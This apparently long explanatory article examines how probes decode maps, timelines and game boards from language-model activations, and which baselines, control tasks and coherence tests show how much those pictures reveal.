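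An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places that share a name, and it makes "Dallas County" a blend of Dallas and counties in general. Barenholtz therefore also used a more informative baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives every Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are static, like word vectors, but each represents one particular place or person.

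The table compares the baselines with Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. It covers only items that have an entity vector. The errors are medians, so half of the predictions have a smaller error than the one shown.

| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
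| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is within the margin of error. For places, the vectors' R² equals Pythia's but is lower than Llama-2's.

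For places, Pythia's median error in kilometres is half that of the entity vectors, although their R² is the same. This can happen if Pythia places most names fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong nearly everywhere. The equal R² therefore makes the two maps seem more alike than they are. Barenholtz describes the entity vectors' map as a blurred version of the one from Llama-2.

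To see what a probe on word vectors might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors resemble those of place names in one part of the world. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "UCLA" and "Purdue", and southern ones to "Mozambican" and "dengue". These words are the geographical counterparts of "ski" and "beach". No single word correlates with latitude or longitude above 0.45, but a probe can combine many weak signals.

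Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison between entity vectors and language models is uneven. Each entity vector is already matched to the correct place, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from a string of characters. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list. Llama-2 has the advantage of having learned from far more text. It also has 4,096 activations per name, compared with 300 numbers in each vector, but the difference in size matters little, because cutting the activations down to 300 components lowers the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. Barenholtz calls the baseline an existence proof that fixed associations, given the right entity, are enough for most of the probe's performance.

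In Llama-2, predicting a place's coordinates from the average of the input vectors for its name's tokens gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as with ordinary word vectors. By layer 24, both scores are 0.88. So the network computes much of the location from the name, though it could still be retrieving a richer set of associations.

### How far does knowing the country get?

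Now consider the same four towns with a border between B and C. If distance no longer matters, and the association is 1/2 for two towns in the same country and 1/8 for two towns in different countries, the leading component is (1, 1, −1, −1), which distinguishes only the two countries. A probe that uses this component puts A and B at 5 km and C and D at 25 km. It loses the order of the towns within each country, but its R² is still 0.80.

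In the preprint *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) prove a similar result for categories that form a tree, such as organisms, animals and birds. If words that are closer on the tree appear together more often, the leading components separate the broadest groups first and then the subgroups. They didn't study places, but continents, countries and provinces form a tree too. In real text, associations between places probably both fade with distance and drop at borders. In Word2Vec, Liétard and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between cities in the same country and 0.24 between cities in different countries.

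Barenholtz measured how accurately places can be located from their country alone. His country-average predictor takes each test place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B. The predictor is given the correct country, so this isn't a fair contest with the model, but the result shows that a high R² on a world map is weak evidence of any geographic detail finer than countries.

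He then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the country the place was in. This discarded the probe's estimates of where places lie within countries, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so those estimates had been making the predictions less accurate.

A direct measure gives the same result. When each country's average is subtracted from both the predictions and the true positions, the remainders correlate at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia, and about 0.05 with GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage lies in sorting places into the right country, which richer word associations would also improve.

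That conclusion depends on using one probe for the whole world. Nearly all the variation in the list lies between countries, so a probe that minimises total error will fit those differences and largely neglect differences within countries. Barenholtz's own data show this effect. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This raised the correlations within countries to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the GloVe vectors could account for, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 holds a fair amount of information about where towns lie within their countries, most of which a linear map from GloVe doesn't capture, and the worldwide probe had missed much of it.

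Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the United States supports the same conclusion. All its places are in one country, so predicting the country's average location for each would score zero, yet their probe on the same 7B model scored 0.80. Barenholtz did not test these places. State averages might explain much of the 0.80, as country averages do for the world map, and entity vectors might also predict the locations well. Until someone runs these comparisons, the American map is better evidence for fine-grained geography than the world map.

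For historical figures, the sceptical reading holds up better. The list spans almost 3,000 years, so a predictor that is given the century and always predicts that century's average scores almost 1.00. Within centuries, no representation orders people well. The correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.14 for the entity vectors, and Llama-2 still reaches only 0.13 after the same removal and retraining that helped so much with places. The probe sorts people roughly into eras but often misses the right century, since half of Llama-2's predictions are off by 84 years or more.

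### Leaving out whole continents

When Gurnee and Tegmark left one country out of the probe's training, the probe still placed that country's towns in roughly the right direction. Barenholtz left out whole continents, one at a time, and predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average. Over all held-out places, Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas left out, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama-2 for American places were off by more than 150 degrees.

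We would expect this if the activations encode regions and the probe learns from its labels where each region is. But even a good map would be hard to recover in this test, because a probe that has never seen an American place has to extrapolate far beyond most of its training data. If position is encoded in waves, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a weighted sum that fits on four continents can be far off on the fifth, even when the waves determine every position exactly. The failure does count against the simpler idea that the network has one direction for latitude and one for longitude that run straight across the whole world, since a probe that had found those directions would have worked on the missing continent too.

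For dates, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. The language models did better than the static vectors, though not well. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27. The largest errors came from the first and last periods, where the probe again had to extrapolate. For the three periods in between, Llama-2's median errors were 97 to 133 years, against 156 to 183 for GloVe. The entity vectors had nearly matched Llama-2 on the ordinary split, so the gap between them on left-out periods suggests that Llama-2's timeline has some continuity that theirs lacks.

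### Is a map made from statistics still a map?

If richer word associations eventually explained everything a probe finds in Llama-2, one could conclude either that there was never a map, only statistics, or that the statistics of text contain a map and the model has learned it.

Karkada and colleagues lean towards the second view. They trace the circles and maps to pairwise word counts but still describe them as "a form of perceptual grounding" that models develop from text alone. Psychologists make a related argument about people. In *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, Gatti and colleagues (2022) argue that a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* concludes that people's own mental maps could come from patterns in language, from perception, or from both.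 On this view, a representation derived from word counts can still be called a map.

For the world map, Barenholtz's results support his warning that accurate probes are not enough to establish a world model. A map can also be decoded from a fixed table of entity vectors, which computes nothing. A language model could differ from the table in how it uses a location after retrieving it, but comparing probe scores cannot measure that.

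The objection is weaker for the Othello board. A city's location doesn't change, so a fixed vector can encode it. But a disc's colour depends on the order of the moves, and averaging one fixed vector per move discards that order. A probe could use the average to find which squares are full, but it couldn't reliably recover the colours.

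## What faults of method can produce a convincing picture?

Static word vectors can produce a blurred world map because text contains geographic information. Other convincing pictures have even less basis. A probe can produce a flawless map from random numbers, and it can correctly fill in almost three-quarters of an Othello board from an untrained network.

### More numbers than towns

If each of 50 towns is given a list of 4,096 random numbers in place of activations, a linear probe for latitude has 4,096 weights to set and only 50 latitudes to match. Infinitely many combinations of weights will then give every town its exact latitude, and the same goes for longitude. A plot of the probe's outputs for these 50 towns would be a perfect map, even though the random numbers contain no information about where the towns are.

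The fault appears when the probe has to place new towns. Without a penalty on large weights, the usual fitting methods choose the smallest weights that match the training towns exactly. Those weights are a combination of the 50 training lists, so the prediction for a new town depends on how much its list overlaps with theirs.

Suppose the random numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying a list by itself, number by number, and adding the products gives about 4,096. Doing the same with two different lists typically gives about 64, positive or negative. Each training town therefore shifts the prediction for a new town by only about 1/64 of its own distance from the average latitude, in a random direction. Fifty such shifts add up to about √50/64, or 11%, of the spread of the true latitudes. If the true latitudes vary by 20 degrees around their average, the predictions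 for new towns vary by about 2 degrees, regardless of where the towns are. The new towns form a small clump in the middle of the map, placed no more accurately than if the probe had guessed the average every time.

More data reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. When there are more items than weights, a probe trained on random numbers still explains a share of the variation in its training data roughly equal to the number of weights divided by the number of items. Gurnee and Tegmark's world list has 39,585 places, and the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 activations per token. Even if every place had been used for training, random numbers would have produced an R² of about 0.2 on those places. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that probes of this size can memorise a good deal, but their maps show only held-out places, so overfitting can't explain the maps.

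Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe exposes the same fault. Wu and colleagues' probes passed this test, which mattered because they had 36 training cities and thousands of activations, much like the case of the 50 towns.

### A probe that learns the task itself

Holding out items doesn't prevent every kind of memorisation. The same words occur in many sentences, so a probe can memorise a word in training that appears again in the test. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can gain this way. Its probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

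Hewitt and Liang then made up a *control task* by assigning a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. "Walk", for example, might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Nothing ELMo has learned about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

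| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learns random tags almost as well as parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

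The large probe's mistakes suggest another way it could compute part of the answer itself. It often tagged the second word of "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined one signal for plural endings with another for proper nouns. The nonlinear Othello probes of 2022 may have combined signals in a similar way to get the colours of the discs.

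Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but a control score depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with one that had random weights. A score that measured only the probe's ability to memorise would not have changed.

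Control tasks are of limited use for the world map because each place appears only once, in either the training set or the test set. Memorising random coordinates for the training places would not help a probe on the held-out ones, so its control score would be about zero. Its selectivity would therefore be high even if it had learned where each country is from its training labels.

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe with enough training data could work out the board by itself even if the activations only preserved the list of moves. One way to test this is to train the same probe on an untrained network.

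### What survives in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It urges researchers to test such findings against explicit alternatives.

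Li and colleagues compared the boards they decoded from their trained Othello network with boards decoded from a network with random weights. Probes on the random network got about 46 to 48 of the 64 squares right (an error rate of 25% to 29%), depending on the layer and the type of probe. The best probe on the trained network got about 63 right.

Always guessing "empty" gets about 30 of the 64 squares right. Li and colleagues give the error rate of this guess as 47% in a footnote, which would mean 34 correct squares, but as 52.95% in the main text, which means 30. A simple count supports the main text. A full game starts with 60 empty squares and ends with none, so on average about 30 squares, or 47% of the board, are empty.

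An untrained network can do better than this guess because each move enters it as a distinct list of 512 random numbers. Its random weights still mix the lists for earlier moves into the activations at the latest token. Sixty random lists of this length are nearly uncorrelated, so a weighted sum of the activations can detect whether a given move's list is present, and therefore whether its square has been played. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the others at random would get about 47 squares right, in the middle of the range that Li and colleagues measured.

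The linear colour probe looks poor compared with this baseline. It got at most 51 squares right on the trained network, only about four more than on random weights. The nonlinear probe improved from 48 squares on random weights to 63 on the trained network. This improvement is also evidence that the nonlinear probe wasn't computing the whole board itself. If its hidden layer could compute flips from a list of moves, it should have done so on the untrained network, but there it was barely better than the linear probe. This evidence is not conclusive, because random weights may scramble the order of the moves, which the probe would need to compute the flips.

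Nanda and colleagues report a baseline about half as high as the one Li and colleagues found. Their linear probe got only 34% to 37% of squares right on a network with random weights. Picking one of the three labels at random would score about the same. Always guessing "empty" would score higher, and a well-trained probe should at least match that, so Li and colleagues' baseline is safer to use.

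An untrained baseline can also make a trained network look worse than it is. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to label parts of speech. It was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that used ELMo's trained word vectors, and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer. But on the random tags, it scored 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on ELMo. Individual words were evidently easier to recognise in the untrained network, so the probe could reach a similar part-of-speech score there by memorising more.

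### A grid from random weights

The untrained Othello network also produced a rough picture of the board's layout. Li and colleagues treated the weights of each square's probe as a point in space, plotted the principal components of the 64 points, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The result looks something like a grid when the probes come from the trained networks, and like what they call "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid" when they come from the untrained one.

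Li and colleagues printed the random network's grid next to the others, so readers can see how much of the pattern appears without training. Random weights can't have learned how the board is laid out, so the pattern probably comes from the correlation between the contents of neighbouring squares. Lee and colleagues later measured the effect of this correlation with their artificial code.

### Answers already in the input

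Researchers can also predict the answer from simple features of the input, without a network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, an October 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg uses such predictions to put probe scores on a common scale.

The *floor* is the best score that anyone could reach from some restricted information, such as the spelling of a place name. If $T$ is the quantity to predict and $O$ is the restricted information, the floor is

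$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The denominator is the total variance of $T$, and the numerator is the average variance of $T$ among items with the same $O$. If places whose names have the same features lie close together, the numerator is small and the floor is high.

The *ceiling*, $\rho_I^2$, is the same quantity for the full input $I$. A network's activations can't reveal more about $T$ than its input does, so no probe can beat the ceiling, apart from chance variation in the test. The distance from floor to ceiling is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

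$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

$U$ is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 for a probe at the ceiling, and negative for a probe below the floor. For labels such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

The ceiling matters because the data can limit how high a probe scores. Garg trained networks to combine noisy results from several studies into one estimate, a task whose floor and ceiling can both be calculated. On a different kind of data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered a similar share of the range between floor and ceiling in both cases (78% and then 82%), so the drop in R² doesn't show that the network's representation had become worse.

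### The floor under the Othello board

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg estimated three floors, each using more information than the last. The first used only the move number and the square's position, and got 62% of squares right. Nanda and colleagues had found a similar figure, 61.8%, by guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game. The second floor added details about the last few moves and reached 66%. The third also included which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and reached 80%.

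That last floor amounts to a board on which nobody ever flips a disc. After the moves C5 and C4, such a board still shows black on D4 and white on D5, although both discs have changed colour. The other 62 squares are correct. Errors increase later in the game as players flip more discs, but the board without flips still gets about 51 of the 64 squares right on average.

The table puts these results in order. The test games differ somewhat between the studies, so small differences mean little.

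| Method | Squares right, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Always guess "empty" | 30 |
| Guess the most common content of the square at that move | 40 |
| Colour probes on random weights | 46 to 48 |
| Record of who played where, without flips | 51 |
| Linear colour probe, trained network | 51 |
| Nonlinear colour probe, trained network | 63 |
| Linear mine/yours probe, trained network | 64 |

Garg also trained new probes on the network that Li and colleagues released. The linear colour probe got 74% of squares right, which is below the floor. The nonlinear colour probe got 89% and recovered 45% of the headroom. The linear mine/yours probe got 99% and recovered 92%.

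The 45% is probably much too low. Li and colleagues got up to 98.3% from nonlinear probes on the same network, which is about 91% of the headroom by the formula. The main reason for the difference is that Garg trained each square's probe on only about 4,700 positions, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Garg describes the resulting scores as lower bounds. The small sample probably hurt the nonlinear probe most because it has many more weights to learn. The linear mine/yours probe did well with the same data.

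In another test, Garg gave a linear probe both the record of who played where and the network's activations. For colours, the probe was 76.8% accurate with the record alone and 76.7% accurate with both, so the activations added nothing to the linear colour picture beyond the record. For mine/yours labels, adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%, so a linear probe could find the effects of the flips in the activations.

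The result depends on the choice of baseline. The same nonlinear colour probe recovers 72% of the headroom when measured from the simplest baseline, but 45% when measured from a higher one. Garg notes that a shortcut that approximated some of the flips would raise the baseline further.

### The floor under the world map

For places, the restricted information is the spelling of the name. Nobody can work out from a name alone how much a perfect reader could know about the location, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which understates the recovered share. A better predictor based on spelling might raise the floor and lower the share further, so the percentages are approximate.

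| Dataset | Headroom recovered, smallest Llama-2 | Headroom recovered, largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 70% | 77% |
| United States | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 21% | 54% |

By this measure the American map does nearly as well as the world map. Entertainment does best among the timelines, partly because its floor is so low (0.16). Garg suggests that the floor is low because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works in the same set, so a predictor can't use an artist's name to date that artist's other songs.

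Beating the spelling baseline doesn't rule out other simple explanations. If the baseline is instead Barenholtz's static entity vectors, which reach an R² of 0.79, the smallest Llama-2 model closes only about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score on the world map.

Some probes are barely more accurate than a baseline that uses only the text. Chen, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could decode a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy from short sequences of words and letters in the conversations. Language models had written those conversations to reveal the attributes, so the probe scores can't show whether the chatbot had formed an internal model of its user.

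### Choices in the drawing

A probe can pass all these tests and still produce a misleading picture. Suppose a probe gives a square a 40% probability of being "mine", 35% "yours" and 25% "empty". A drawing that shows only the most likely label puts a solid disc on the square, just as it would if the probability were 99%. The shading on Li and colleagues' boards and Karvonen's chess heat maps avoids this problem. Shading doesn't help when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label, so the picture should be printed beside the true board.

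Colour can make a map look more accurate than it is. The continent colours on the world map come from the database, not the model, and they help readers see continents in a loose cloud of dots. If a probe placed every town at the centre of its country, the colours would still form neat blocks. Readers can judge the positions alone by imagining the map in grey.

Coastlines under the dots would have a similar effect, because they come from an atlas and suggest shapes that the dots may not form. So do the lines between neighbouring squares in the plot of probe weights from the Othello network. Li and colleagues knew which squares were neighbours and drew the lines themselves. Without the lines, the jumbled grid from the random network would be much harder to recognise as a grid.

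When the test set is small, picking the best-scoring layer can make a picture look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 30 layers that contain no geographic information on nine held-out cities. If the layers gave independent results, the best of them would typically show a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and true latitude by luck. Layers in a real network resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. With thousands of held-out places, the effect hardly matters. Garg avoided the problem for Othello by choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it on another.

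The best layer may also depend on the measure. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first).

The choice of example matters especially for boards, because a probe that gets 98.3% of squares right still makes about one mistake per board. If the mistakes were independent, only a third of boards would have no errors, so a flawless board in a figure would be better than most. The moment in the game matters too. Li and colleagues found that their moderately sized probes were most accurate for squares that had last changed neither very recently nor very long ago, so a board drawn just after a large flip may look worse than one drawn a few moves later.

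### A checklist for reading such a picture

1. Does it show only held-out items? Gurnee and Tegmark's maps and timelines pass. So do Nanda and colleagues' mine/yours boards and Karvonen's chess boards. The boards of 2022 pass a weaker version, because Li and colleagues didn't hold out whole games.
2. Does the score collapse when the labels are shuffled? The 17 models that Wu and colleagues tested pass. The main results for the Othello boards and the 2023 maps don't include this test, though their large held-out sets make simple memorisation unlikely.
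3. Does the same probe do much worse on an untrained network? The nonlinear Othello board and the chess board pass. The checkers board passes by a much smaller margin, and the linear black-and-white Othello board barely passes. The main results for the 2023 maps include no such comparison.
4. Does it beat a prediction from simple features of the input? The mine/yours board passes easily, and the nonlinear colour board passes when its probe has enough training data. The linear colour board fails. The world and American maps beat spelling, but the New York map doesn't do so convincingly.
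5. Can the reader see errors and uncertainty? The shaded Othello boards and the chess heat maps show how confident the probe is. On the world map, colour reveals places on the wrong continent, but a French town in the wrong part of France looks the same as one in the right place.
6. Would another layer or example look as good? The scores behind the world map level off about halfway through the network, so the choice of layer 50 makes little difference. For their edited boards, Li and colleagues published 100 randomly chosen cases alongside the one in the paper.

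## Is the world behind the picture coherent?

A board that passes every check on that list is decodable, and successful edits show that the network uses it. The network could still break the rules in situations that its training rarely covered. A model can even predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking a board at all, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a version of Connect Four.

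Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A column is a legal choice as long as it has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a "model" that always gives every column a probability of one seventh will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can do this without storing anything about the board because the legal moves hardly ever depend on the position.

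A test that checks one move at a time can miss differences that only show up over longer sequences. If column 3 has room for two more discs on one board and five on another, both boards allow a disc there now, but only the second allows three more. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

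Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea, both of which use only a model's outputs. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model correctly allows after one sequence but not the other, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

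### Taxi rides in Manhattan

They applied the tests to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

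| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The first network also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. All three networks look excellent by the older standards.

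The compression test is very strict. For each pair of routes, it draws 30 continuations after one route and requires every move in them to have a probability above 1% after the other route too. A single failure gives the pair a score of zero. If the continuations averaged 40 moves (an invented figure) and each move had the same independent chance of failing, a failure rate of one in 1,700 would fail half the pairs. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the network gets half of Manhattan wrong.

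Detours show more directly that something is wrong. At each step, Vafa and colleagues had a fixed probability of replacing the network's chosen move with the legal move it had ranked lowest. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its routes without detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of the moves, and 6% when they replaced 10%. Its training data contained no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced 75% of the moves.

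They ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had released. The network trained on synthetic games, which is the source of the best-known board picture, passed. It scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal whatever the detours. The network trained on championship games, which gives a poorer board picture, failed the tests, scoring 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Only 5% of its games stayed legal with random detours at 10% of its moves.

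The two kinds of evidence don't always agree so well. In the network trained on shortest routes, a probe found the right intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 for compression. Large language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 on a compression test that compared different sets of clues with the same meaning.

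### Two maps from one network

Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the network's routes, without looking at its activations. They sampled 6,400 pairs of places, had the network generate a route for each, and used a program to turn the routes into streets:

1. The program puts every intersection at its true location, with no streets.
2. It follows each route move by move. If a real street leads in the stated direction, it draws that street.
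3. If there is no such street, it draws a false one to a nearby intersection, choosing the one from which it can follow the rest of the route furthest.

The program allows only one street per direction at each intersection, and it limits how long streets can be and how many can meet. For the network trained on random walks, it produces a tangled map in which some streets labelled north-west run east and others would need flyovers to cross other streets.

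The researchers considered whether a network that had a good map but made occasional mistakes might produce the same tangle. To test this, they took a set of correct routes, changed one direction at random in as many of them as the network had got wrong, and ran the program again. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

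Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a preprint from September, dispute that conclusion. They drew a second map from the same network, this time using its activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many moments when a taxi was there. They then trained a linear probe on 80% of the intersections to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. On the other 20%, the probe had an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 for a network with random weights. Their map looks almost exactly like Manhattan, though it includes the intersections used to train the probe.

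The network also holds information about how the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signal for an intersection and then gave the network a legal move. For 76.6% of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than the signal for any other.

To test whether the network uses the taxi's position, researchers edited the network's activations to put the taxi, in effect, at a different intersection one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the move that would reach the destination from there. When they used signals for randomly chosen intersections instead, the network made that move in 8% of cases.

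If the internal map is this good, the illegal moves need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to how the network tracks the taxi's position. It packs the signals for 4,516 intersections into about 244 dimensions, a small part of its activation space, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the network may predict a move that is legal there but not at the true position.

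The signal weakens most when a taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, which seldom happens in training rides. The start and end points in the map test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of positions in the test and 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street network.

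This may also explain why random errors produced a better map than the network did. Changing one direction in a correct route leaves the rest intact, so the program can repair the route with one false street. If the network has mixed up two distant intersections, its later moves fit another part of the city, and the program has to account for them using short streets near the taxi's real position.

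To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

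They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs they examined, both routes decoded to the same, correct intersection, but 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though the decoded intersections still matched almost every time. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the ride is hard, even if the network correctly represents the two routes as ending in the same place.

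The reply works only for the network trained on random walks. In the two trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could decode just 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe for street connections was right 24% and 12% of the time. Those networks seem to have poor internal maps as well as poor outputs. The random-walk network has a faithful internal map, but its outputs on long rides still don't fit a single city because it misplaces the taxi on that map.

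### Land or water

Maps can also be drawn from the outputs of large language models. In *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, a blog post from August 2025, a writer who goes by "henry" asked dozens of models whether points across the globe were land or water. The instruction begins "If this location is over land, say 'Land'" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each pixel shows the probability of "Land" relative to "Water". For models that don't reveal probabilities, henry usually asked four times and used the share of "Land" answers. Most maps have one pixel for every two degrees, which takes about 16,000 questions.

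Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion weights, answered "Land" everywhere. The 7-billion-weight model produced smooth blobs of land roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and the largest models from several companies produced recognisable continents. henry argues that a model that had only memorised places would produce spikes of land around cities, so the smooth blobs suggest some internal notion of distance.

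The method uses no probe, so training labels cannot have supplied the geography. But it has its own weaknesses. One of the Qwen maps contains a cross where latitude and longitude are the same number, which must come from the digits in the question. A version of Qwen tuned for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version, perhaps because the tuning changed how the model answers more than the information it contains. Readers of the post similarly pointed out that a person could know geography well and still be unable to say whether a given pair of coordinates is on land.

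Even a perfect map of this kind would show only that the answers to one type of question match the Earth. Testing for coherence would require asking about the same places in other ways. One reader suggested asking whether the point a given number of miles north and east of Paris is on land. If the answers to such questions disagreed with the coordinate map, the model would be giving inconsistent answers about the same places.

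### Learning a new task

Another way to look for a world model is to give the network a new task. Someone who understands Othello positions can learn from a few examples to judge which player controls the edges, and will give the same answer for the same board whatever moves led to it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to develop a measurement they call an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalise from limited data. The method trains the whole network further and examines its new outputs, unlike most probes, which read activations.

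For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small number of games with these labels. They recorded its predictions for other games and repeated the procedure with new random labels. They then compared the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ for pairs of games:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid \text{same board})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid \text{different boards})$$

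R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answers for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. A network that always outputs 0 does perfectly on R-IB and fails D-IB. In the paper's tables, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

They also tested a much simpler world, a "lattice" of five positions in a row. At each step, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put, and cannot go past either end. The table compares transformers, the type of network behind Othello-GPT and today's language models, with an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

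| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on the sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
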